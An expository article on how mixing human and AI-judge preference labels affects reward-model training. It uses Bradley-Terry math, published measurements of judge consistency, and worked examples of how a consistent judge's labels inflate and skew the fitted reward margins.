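# Mixing human and AI preference labels: differences of scale in reward-model training

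## How comparisons become a reward scale

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates how good the response is as a single number. AI developers use reward models to steer language models toward the kind of answer people like. They train reward models on comparisons, in which a labeler looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The labelers used to be people, but AI judges, which are language models prompted to make the same choice, now do much of this work, and many training sets contain both kinds of label. The two sources disagree about some things. They also differ in consistency, which is how predictably a source gives the same verdict on the same or similar pairs, whether or not the verdict is right. Under the standard training method, a source's consistency affects the size of the scores.

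### From a pick to a margin

The basic record is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response is better. Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024), who published a recipe for training open reward models, give an example in which a user asks a chatbot how to get a girlfriend to cook more. The response labeled as better suggests telling her how much the user enjoys her cooking and appreciates the work behind it. The other vaguely recommends more harmonious interactions.

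Developers could ask labelers for a grade instead. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried this for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on the method. They report that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful as grades in tests on synthetic tasks.

A pick contains no number, though, and a reward model has to output one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It takes the score r of each response and gives the probability that a labeler prefers A to B:

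P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is called the margin. Solving the formula for the margin gives the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 − p)). A response that wins 65% of the time has a margin of 0.62 over the other, and one that wins 95% of the time has a margin of 2.94. The margin grows faster as the win rate nears 100%. Going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65 to the margin, about as much as going from 50% to 84%.

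Only the differences between scores are meaningful. If every score went up by 100, each predicted probability would stay the same, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the probabilities stay the same even if the shift differs from prompt to prompt.

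Training consists of adjusting the network to make a loss as small as possible on average over the pairs. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose a dataset holds a hundred similar pairs, each with a clear answer and a rambling one, and labelers chose the clear answer in 65 of them. The average loss is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.647 at a margin of 0.62, and 1.08 at a margin of 2.94, where each of the 35 pairs that went the other way has a loss of about 3.0. The loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals 0.65, so the fitted margin matches the log-odds of the labels.

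The words "of much the same kind" matter in that example because a given response in reward-model data typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with the public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One such leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, over 26,000 per model on average. With so few comparisons per response, the reward model has to estimate a pair's win rate from labelers' choices on similar pairs.

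A label that records only the winner is a hard label, and the loss above assumes one. A soft target is a probability between 0 and 1 that takes the winner's place. With target t for response A and margin m, the loss becomes

−t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m)

and it is smallest when σ(m) = t. A target of 0.6 corresponds to a margin of 0.41. Putting a soft target of 0.65 on all hundred pairs in the example would lead to the same fitted margin as 65 hard labels one way and 35 the other. A hard label on an isolated pair behaves differently, since the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and no finite margin is best. What holds margins down in practice is the presence of similar pairs on which the labeler chose the other way, along with the limits of the network and the length of training.

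### The labeler's hidden factor

Nothing in the formula so far describes the labeler. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model of how people choose. Each response has a fixed true quality q. A labeler judges by that quality plus a personal bias toward each response. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a scale parameter of 1 and slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explicitly makes this assumption, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

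With a different spread, the quality gap gets multiplied by one over that spread. This multiplier is the inverse temperature, β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · (q(A) − q(B)))

At β = 0 the labeler picks at random. As β grows without limit, the labeler always picks the better response, however slight its lead. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses this version of the model for paid annotators and treats β as a measure of effort, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full commitment. The cap at 1 suits the paper's question about pay, but an unusually consistent labeler can have a higher β. A labeler can also have a high β and poor judgment, for example by always picking the longer response when nobody asked for length.

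A noisy labeler with β = 0.5 who compares two responses with a quality gap of 2 will choose the better response 73% of the time. So will a steady labeler with β = 2 who compares two responses with a gap of 0.5, because the product of β and the gap is 1 in both cases. More comparisons of the same kind from either labeler would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but would not separate β from the gap. Economists and marketing researchers know this problem from models of consumer choice. Bierlaire shows in *Note on the scale parameter* that the data determine only the products of the scale parameter and the coefficients, so analysts customarily set the scale to 1 and estimate the coefficients. He adds that the scale parameter still exists even when the data cannot identify it. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, complained that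 marketing researchers did not generally recognize that, as a result, the unit of the fitted scale is inversely related to the variance of the noise.

Reward modeling follows the same custom. Developers implicitly set β to 1, so the network's score r represents β · q. This does no harm with a single labeler, or a single crowd that behaves consistently, because every margin is multiplied by the same factor. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead fixes the scale by requiring the weights on the reward's components to add up to one and letting a temperature absorb the remaining scale. With a second source of labels, developers can measure the ratio between the two sources' factors, but only if something ties both sources to the same qualities. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons to set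 the unit and gives each AI judge its own sensitivity relative to that unit, plus a separate term for the judge's biases.

### Where the labels come from

Ziegler and colleagues bought their human labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They supplied written instructions and about a hundred example comparisons of their own. They then sent a stream of prompts with four responses each, and a worker picked the best response. Five workers answered each query in a 5% sample so that the researchers could estimate agreement. Such questions often have no clear right answer, and the researchers report a good deal of disagreement even among people who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent.

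In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study of AI feedback, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2 as the judge. They prompted it with instructions, a text and two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2. They then took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word and rescaled them to add up to one. Because the order of the candidates can affect the judgment, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This produces a soft target, such as 0.6 against 0.4, which a developer can keep or round to a hard label.

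Developers use AI labels mostly because they are cheap and fast. Lee and colleagues estimate that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. AI labels also make it easier to cover specific topics, because a developer who wants pairs about safety, for example, can write a rubric and have a model label as many as needed. But AI judges have known biases, and *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists biases related to an answer's position, its length and whether it came from a model of the judge's own family. Developers who want the volume of AI labels and the authority of human ones therefore tend to use both. Mixing them does not always help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarization on both kinds of label, the resulting language model did no better than one that relied on human labels alone.

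One version of Xiong and colleagues' training set has about 528,000 pairs from six collections, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged about 281,000 of them, or 53%. In a smaller version, GPT-4's share was about 30%. Most of the increase came from using every possible pair of graded responses in one GPT-4 collection, where the smaller version had used a single pair per prompt. Training on both versions used the same log loss, which has no term for the source of a label.

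### What the scores do afterwards

In best-of-n sampling, the simplest use of a reward model, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores within a prompt affects this choice. Sun and colleagues argue for this kind of reason that a reward model needs to recover the true reward only up to an order-preserving transformation.

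Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, also depends on the size of the margins. Developers usually maximize the average score minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If λ = 1 and two responses were equally likely at the start, a margin of 0.62 gives the higher-scoring one 65% of their combined probability, and a margin of 2.94 gives it 95%.

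Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so a uniform change in scale is easy to correct. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Normalization isn't enough when margins are larger on some prompts than on others for reasons unrelated to quality, because any single λ will then push the language model too hard on some prompts or too little on others.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the same log loss without a separate reward model. It replaces the score with λ times the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the starting model's, so the consistency of the labels directly affects the language model's probabilities.

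### The problem with two sources

Suppose that, on a certain kind of pair, people choose response A 65% of the time and a single AI judge, which mostly repeats its own verdicts, chooses it 95% of the time. The human labels fit a margin of 0.62 and the judge's labels fit 2.94. If both sets of labels go into one loss with β implicitly set to 1, the reward model fits a single margin between those two values, and where that margin falls depends on how many pairs each source contributed. Neither the labels alone nor the loss can distinguish a judge that rates the quality gap 4.8 times as large as people do from one that is 4.8 times as consistent about the same gap. On prompts where the judge's preferences differ from the crowd's, its more consistent labels can determine which response scores higher.

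## How consistent AI judges and human annotators are

The 65% and 95% in the last example are invented. Only measurement can show how much more often real AI judges repeat their own labels than crowds of human annotators do, and the published figures are easy to misread because "agreement" can mean several things.

### Three kinds of agreement

Self-agreement is how often a labeler gives the same verdict when shown a pair again. Agreement between labelers is how often two people or two models pick the same response. Agreement with a human reference is how often a labeler picks the response chosen by a person or by the majority of several people.

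A labeler can be consistent with itself and still often disagree with people. A judge that always picks the longer response agrees with itself every time, but it agrees with people only as often as they prefer the longer response. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that crowdworkers hired to compare chatbot answers preferred the longer one 62% of the time.

The first two kinds of agreement determine how large the fitted margins are. The third bears on whether those margins point the right way.

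### Slips and tastes

Labels from a crowd of annotators vary for two reasons. Annotators make mistakes because they are tired or rushed, or because the two responses are close in quality. They also have different preferences, so someone who likes short answers will disagree with someone who likes thorough ones, however carefully both read.

Pooled labels don't show whether individual annotators are inconsistent or different annotators have different tastes. If a crowd picks response A 65% of the time on some kind of pair, each person may have a 65% chance of picking A, or 65% of the people may always pick A and the rest always pick B. In both cases, the reward model fits a margin of 0.62 and two different people agree 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Telling the cases apart requires showing the same pair to the same person again. The second answer matches the first 54.5% of the time if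 the variation comes from individual inconsistency, and every time if it comes from differences in taste.

An AI judge with a fixed prompt applies one set of preferences, so the remaining noise in its labels comes from random errors. A developer can remove most of these by setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a language model always output its most probable next word. (This setting is separate from the inverse temperature β.) A crowd's labels are therefore noisier than a single judge's partly because they combine different people's preferences. Even a thousand perfectly consistent annotators would produce small margins if their tastes differed.

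### The AlpacaFarm measurements

Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human labelers so that researchers could test training methods without paying for new labels each time. To get human labels to check it against, they gave 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a test of 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. Both filters probably made the group more uniform than an unselected one, and the second brought its labels closer to GPT-4's.

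Dubois and colleagues compared human and AI preference labels with the majority vote of three people. Another person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. A single GPT-4 prompt and a pool of 13 simulated annotators each agreed with it 65% of the time, and their best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%.

They also measured variance, which they define as how often a label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source. It was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt. If every pair were equally clear, people would pick the response more popular among them about 73% of the time, and GPT-4 would pick the one it usually prefers about 92% of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of about 1.0 and 2.4, so GPT-4's margins would be about 2.4 times as large as people's. This conversion is rough because real pairs differ in difficulty.

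The two variances measure slightly different things. The human labels for a pair came from different people, so the 0.35 includes both mistakes and differences of taste, and no one labeled the same pair twice. The GPT-4 labels came from one prompt at a sampling temperature of 0. Dubois and colleagues don't explain the remaining 0.1, but they randomized which response came first, so if GPT-4 preferred one position, that would produce some of the variance.

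Dubois and colleagues built their pool of 13 simulated annotators from three OpenAI models so that the labels would vary as human ones do. Five annotators used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used the older Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts included an instruction to prefer long or short answers. Most of the disagreement among the annotators came from the choice of model. The pool's variance was 0.26, which was below that of human annotators, so for training labels they also flipped 25% of the verdicts at random, raising the variance to 0.43.

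### Over-optimization with noisy and steady labels

A language model trained against a reward model usually improves for a while and then gets worse, because it starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This decline is called over-optimization. To look for it, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and optimized against them increasingly hard, using methods including reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. They tracked how often labelers preferred the resulting answers to those of Davinci003.

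As optimization continued, the win rate rose and then fell, both with human labels and with labels from the pool that had 25% of its labels flipped. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall, so a researcher relying on those labels would have concluded that much longer optimization was safe.

A follow-up experiment with best-of-n sampling tested the effects of random label errors and differences in annotators' preferences separately. The win rate kept rising when the labels came from the 13 annotators without random flips. Dubois and colleagues then flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 25% was the lowest rate at which the win rate fell. In this setting, over-optimization came mostly from random errors, and differing preferences contributed little.

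Because GPT-4 also did the evaluating, the GPT-4 result shows only that GPT-4 kept favoring the answers as optimization continued, not that people did. People compared some of the finished models with Davinci003. The model trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on labels from the noisy simulator won 43%, compared with 44% for the starting model. Consistent GPT-4 labels were thus useful for training, more so than simulated labels with realistic noise but less so than human labels.

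For reinforcement learning, Dubois and colleagues settled on a λ (the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model) of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with the noisy simulated ones. Noisier labels produce smaller reward margins, which call for a smaller λ, but a tenfold difference is more than the two variances would suggest.

### Agreement with people in 2026

AI judges have improved a lot since 2023, but their agreement with individual people has changed little. Two measurements use votes from Arena, a website where users put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) labeled 155,577 Arena pairs with Google's Gemini 3 Flash for an experiment on weighting training data. They left out ties and multi-turn conversations. They asked the judge to pick the better response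 from the user's perspective, and its choices matched the users' votes 68.12% of the time. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) ran a similar comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 39,716 pairs without ties from another Arena dataset and found 68.34% agreement.

These figures are similar to AlpacaFarm's 65% to 68% partly by coincidence, since Dubois and colleagues compared the judge with a majority of three people, while Arena records one user's vote per pair. When users disagree, single votes limit how high any judge's agreement can be. If users split 68 to 32 on every pair, a judge that always picked the more popular response would match 68% of votes, the highest rate possible. If users split 80 to 20, a judge would also match 68% by picking the popular response on 80% of pairs and the unpopular one on the rest (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The second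 judge would be wrong on a fifth of pairs, possibly in the same way every time. One vote per pair is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

Xu and Sun also report a higher agreement between GPT-5.2 and users, 72.05%, on the 5,360 pairs that included a response from GPT-4-1106-Preview. That chatbot won about 76% of those comparisons, so always picking it would have matched more votes than GPT-5.2 did. The correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and the users' votes on these pairs was only 0.18.

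### Asking a judge twice

Newer studies measure self-agreement directly by running the same judge on the same pair several times. They usually report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all the runs agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 17 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, and on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs in which one response is objectively correct. Twelve of the judges had an alpha above 0.93 on MT-Bench. The paper also measured how often swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict. The table gives both measures for five of the judges.

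| Judge | Alpha, MT-Bench | Verdicts that change with order, MT-Bench | Alpha, JudgeBench | Verdicts that change with order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 7.8% | 0.891 | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest alpha on MT-Bench. Its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs when the responses stayed in the same order, but on more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs its verdict depended on which response came first. Consistency on an identical prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will treat the same comparison in a slightly different form. This matters for reward models because they learn from similar pairs rather than identical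 ones.

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on a different task. They had ten models sort 200 sentences from movie reviews into five grades of sentiment. Running the same prompt twice at a sampling temperature of 0.7 changed between 0% and 16% of the answers, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answers in both runs, but changed 10.5% of them when the researchers reversed the numbering of the grades. The three least repeatable models were among the four that generated the most hidden text before answering, which the researchers treat only as an association.

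Not every study finds that AI judges are consistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three runs on MT-Bench gave an alpha of 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3, all well below the study's desired threshold of 0.8. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. On a benchmark of summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were consistent when they rated coherence but very inconsistent when they rated fluency. *Reliability without Validity* also used MT-Bench, so the benchmark alone can't explain why the two studies' results differ. The models, prompts, rating scales and sampling settings could all contribute.

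Judges are also less consistent on close pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked judges the same question 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. If a pair needs exactly 11 trials, the judge gives its usual verdict only about 73% of the time, the same rate that AlpacaFarm's variance implies for people. The average probably covers many easy pairs with nearly fixed verdicts and some that are close to coin tosses. The paper also found that forcing a judge to pick a winner can overstate the evidence that one response is better.

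Disagreements between different judges also concentrate around ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, three AI judges compared pairs of replies and could call a tie. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of the pairs, or 82% to 91% excluding pairs that either judge called a tie.

### Estimates of noise in whole datasets

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't be used to measure how often repeated labels agree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates noise with Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels that conflict with a confident prediction.

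| Dataset | Labeler | Samples | Flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The two datasets with the highest noise ratios have human labels, but HelpSteer also has human labels and its ratio is lower than that of the AI-labeled UltraFeedback. How the labels were collected seems to matter more than who gave them. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain grades for individual responses, while HH-RLHF records which of two responses a crowdworker picked and SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Pan and colleagues' reward models score one response at a time, but a response that wins one comparison can lose another to a better response. If they also ran Cleanlab on single responses, many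 comparison labels would look like noise even if the labelers were careful.

The method also cannot detect a steady bias. If a judge always favors long answers, a model can learn to predict the judge's labels, so Cleanlab will not flag them. A low ratio therefore means that the labels are predictable, which is closer to consistency than to correctness.

### Random flips and temperature

Both a low β and random flips make labels less consistent, but they affect the margins differently. Let m be the margin that a labeler's choices would imply without any flips. If each label then flips with probability ε, the labeler's choices follow

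P(A preferred to B) = (1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · (1 − σ(m))

At AlpacaFarm's flip rate of 25%, this probability never exceeds 0.75, even when one response is perfect and the other is gibberish, so the log-odds never exceed log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. A flip rate of 5% would allow log-odds of up to 2.94. Lowering β sets no such limit, because a large enough quality gap still makes the choice nearly certain. The table compares a 25% flip rate with halving β, since the two have the same effect on very small gaps.

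| Log-odds without noise | With 25% flips | With β halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 4.00 |

Dubois and colleagues argue that their flips leave the underlying preferences unchanged because the noise is unbiased. That holds for which response wins on average, but the flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. If response A is 2 better than B, and B is 2 better than C, labels with 25% flips imply a margin of 0.80 for each of those pairs. Those margins would put A 1.60 above C, but the labels that compare A with C directly imply only 1.05. No set of scores fits all three margins, so a reward model under the Bradley-Terry formula can fit them only approximately. Multiplying every margin by the same number, which can undo a change of β, therefore can't undo flips.

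Real crowds probably have both kinds of noise. Hesitation over two similar responses resembles a low β. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers marked the response they chose as only slightly better in about 18% of their choices, and Dubois and colleagues trained on these as ordinary hard labels. Random clicking resembles flips, and a worker who clicks at random on half the pairs produces a 25% flip rate. Disagreement within a crowd can also resemble flips. If a quarter of the people always prefer short answers and everyone else always prefers long ones, the log-odds for a long answer over a short one stay at 1.10 however much the lengths differ, although nobody has made a mistake.

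### How far the premise holds

For training data, the relevant human measure is how often people agree with each other, because each pair usually goes to whichever worker is available. *MindTailor* cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed on about 81% of pairs without ties and disagreed on 19%. The comparable figure for a judge is how often its repeated verdicts on a pair differ when the order of the responses is random. Qwen 3 8B's verdict depended on the order in 18.9% of MT-Bench cases, so it would give different verdicts on about half of those, or 9.5% of all cases. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figure would be under 2%, plus a little for random variation between runs. Single judges with a fixed prompt thus seem more consistent than crowds, and the strongest recent judges much more so. The evidence is weaker for close pairs and for judges like those in *Rating Roulette*.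 Mixing several judges also brings back some of the variety of a crowd. It is unclear how much more consistent a judge is than one careful person, because none of these studies had people label the same pairs twice.

A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the two separately for judges that score each response three times. In AlpacaFarm, the majority of four labels from one of the best GPT-4 annotators still differed from the majority of four people on about a third of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human vote. If people pick the popular response 73% of the time, even a judge that always picked it would differ from a majority of four on about 18% of pairs. The remaining 15% or so looks like a real difference between GPT-4's preferences and the crowd's. More human labels would average out individual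 mistakes, but more labels from the same judge would not remove this difference.

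## What training on the pooled data does to the margins

Two label sources with different values of β pull one reward model toward different margins. The fitted margins depend on whether the sources labeled the same pairs and whether they have the same preferences. The standard formula accounts for neither. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the formula implicitly assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, and a common extension gives each annotator a separate β.

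The numbers in the next three subsections are worked examples calculated from the Bradley-Terry formula and the log loss, not results from published experiments. The calculations assume that the network is flexible enough, and trains for long enough, to reach the lowest loss that the labels allow.

### Both sources label the same pairs

Take the crowd that prefers response A 65% of the time and the judge that prefers it 95% of the time. If a share s of the labels comes from the judge, A wins this fraction of all the comparisons:

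p̄ = (1 − s) · 0.65 + s · 0.95

The average log loss depends on the labels only through p̄ and has the same form as the loss for a soft target of p̄, so it is lowest when σ(margin) = p̄. The reward model in effect averages the win rates and then takes the log-odds. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the same condition for any number of annotators.

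With equal numbers of human and judge labels, p̄ is 80% and the fitted margin is 1.39, below the midpoint of 1.78 between the crowd's 0.62 and the judge's 2.94. With ten judge labels for every human label, p̄ rises to 92.3% and the margin to 2.48. Neither the crowd nor the judge prefers A at either of these rates. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between human raters, makes the same objection to pooling, that the model fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator.

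The size of the distortion varies from pair to pair. Suppose the crowd's and the judge's labels reflect exactly the same quality gaps, with β = 1 for the crowd and β = 4 for the judge, and each supplies half of the labels.

| Quality gap | Crowd's margin | Judge's margin | Pooled margin | Pooled margin ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.79 | 1.8 |
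| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.76 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4.70 | 1.2 |

For tiny gaps, σ is almost a straight line, so averaging win rates is the same as averaging margins, and the pooled margin is the gap times the average β of 2.5. For large gaps, the judge almost never picks the worse response, so nearly all picks of it come from the crowd, which supplies only half the labels. This halves the odds of a loss, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the crowd's margin however large the gap is. With ten judge labels per human label, the multiplier for tiny gaps is 3.7 and the constant for large ones is log 11, or 2.40.

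Training on the pooled data therefore enlarges trivial differences the most, relative to their size. A gap of 4 is eight times as large as a gap of 0.5, but its pooled margin is only 4.2 times as large. A language model trained on these scores gets too much reward for small improvements compared with large ones.

The pooled margins also don't add up, as with random flips. If A is 2 better than B, and B is 2 better than C, the table gives a margin of 2.76 for each step, or 5.51 in total before rounding, but the labels that compare A with C directly imply 4.70. Dong and colleagues add the log-odds around the triangle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and show that any total other than zero rules out an exact fit. They also derive a lower bound on the extra loss that grows with the square of the total. Here the total is 0.81, even though both labelers agree perfectly about quality. Dividing all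 the scores by a constant can't fix this, because the margins are stretched by different amounts at different gaps.

### Each source labels its own prompts

A developer might instead use a crowd for creative writing and a judge for coding. Suppose that a typical pair has the same quality gap in both domains, and that the crowd picks the better response 65% of the time and the judge 95%. The reward model then learns a margin of 0.62 on writing and 2.94 on coding. The loss never compares a poem with a program, so training doesn't put the two margins on a common scale. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that we can infer only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise from choices on a prompt.

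In practice, the separation will be less clean. A network uses many of the same internal features for both domains, so a preference for clear explanations learned from confident coding labels could also raise its margins on writing. Clean separation assumes that the network can tell the domains apart and has enough data in each.

The difference in scale matters once a developer trains a language model against the scores. In Rafailov and colleagues' solution, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(margin/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 1.9 on writing and by 19 on coding. If the better response starts out a tenth as likely as the worse one, it ends up with 16% of their combined probability on writing and 66% on coding.

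No choice of λ fixes both domains. At λ = 0.5, the factor is 3.4 on writing and 361 on coding. Raising λ to 4.76 lowers the coding factor to 1.9, but it also lowers the writing factor to 1.14, so the human labels have hardly any effect. The average divergence, which developers often watch during training, can hide the imbalance. If the two responses start out equally likely and λ = 1, the divergence is 0.05 on writing and 0.49 on coding, for an average of 0.27.

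Direct preference optimization has the same problem. The smaller scale can also slow learning in policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly nudge the language model toward higher-scoring responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores vary little across the starting model's responses, the true reward rises slowly. Two equally likely responses with a margin of 0.62 have a score variance of about 0.10, against 2.17 for a margin of 2.94. Best-of-n sampling avoids both problems because it ignores the size of the margins.

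Developers often rescale scores before training the policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If the mean and deviation come from a batch that contains both domains, every score gets the same divisor and the ratio of 4.76 remains. Computing them separately for each prompt would remove the ratio, but it would also give every prompt the same spread, which magnifies noise on prompts whose responses are almost equally good.

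*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image generators, converts raw scores to expected win rates against the starting model's outputs, partly because updates are hard to balance when reward models have different ranges. A win rate can't exceed 1, so this limits the damage from extreme scores. But if the win rates come from the reward model's own margins, a coding response still gets a 95% win rate and an equally superior writing response gets 65%.

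Reward scales can differ between prompts even when all the labels come from a single source. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The relationship between a response's score and its rank differed from prompt to prompt. A second source with a different β adds a systematic difference to this variation.

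### The sources like different things

So far the judge and the crowd have agreed about quality. To model disagreement, we describe each response by a few measurable features, such as accuracy and length, and write x for the list of differences between response A and response B. A source's weights w are how much it values each feature. The sum of each difference times its weight, w·x, is the quality gap according to that source. The crowd picks A with probability σ(β_H w_H·x) and the judge with probability σ(β_J w_J·x). The reward model has a single list of weights, v, and its margin is v·x.

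For a single pair, the slope of the log loss with respect to v is (σ(v·x) − y) · x, where y is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. At the lowest loss the slopes cancel out over all the data. With n_H human labels and n_J judge labels, and with E standing for the average over pairs, this means

n_H · E[(σ(v·x) − σ(β_H w_H·x)) x] + n_J · E[(σ(v·x) − σ(β_J w_J·x)) x] = 0

For small gaps, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4. The halves cancel, and so do the quarters. If the two sources labeled pairs with the same mix of feature differences, the averages over x also drop out, which leaves

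v = (n_H β_H w_H + n_J β_J w_J) / (n_H + n_J)

The judge's share of the learned direction is therefore

n_J β_J / (n_J β_J + n_H β_H)

If a judge and a crowd supply equal numbers of labels and the judge's β is three times the crowd's, the judge determines 75% of the direction. The rough ratio of 2.4 from the AlpacaFarm measurements would give 71%. If the judge's β were three times the crowd's but it supplied only 30% of the labels, it would still determine 56% of the direction.

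The mechanism is clearest at the start of training, when all margins are near 0 and every label affects the weights with the same strength. The crowd's labels on similar pairs often disagree, so most of their effect cancels. The judge's labels mostly agree, so their effects add up. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) observe in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* that mixing datasets implicitly weights each one by its share of the examples, which matches the formula when every source has the same β.

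Suppose the crowd chooses based only on accuracy and the judge based only on length, with β values of 1 and 3 and equal numbers of labels. The reward model gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 1.5, so a more accurate answer scores higher than a longer one only if its lead in accuracy is more than three times the other's lead in length. The crowd would tend to pick the more accurate answer whatever the lengths.

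The formula assumes that the gaps are small, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the fit has no penalty on large weights. It also assumes that the lists w_H and w_J have the same overall size, since otherwise β would absorb the difference. If the judge's pairs vary more in length than the crowd's, the judge will have more influence over the weight on length than the formula gives it.

For large gaps, the formula overstates the influence of a consistent judge. Suppose that on some kind of pair 65% of people choose A and the judge chooses B 95% of the time. With three human labels for every judge label, the average win rate for A is 50%, so with fewer human labels than that the model scores B higher. The ratio of the log-odds would put this threshold at 4.76 human labels instead of three. On a single kind of pair, the threshold depends on how far each win rate is from 50%, which is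 15 percentage points for the people and 45 for the judge. That distance can't exceed 50 points even for a perfectly consistent judge, however large its β.

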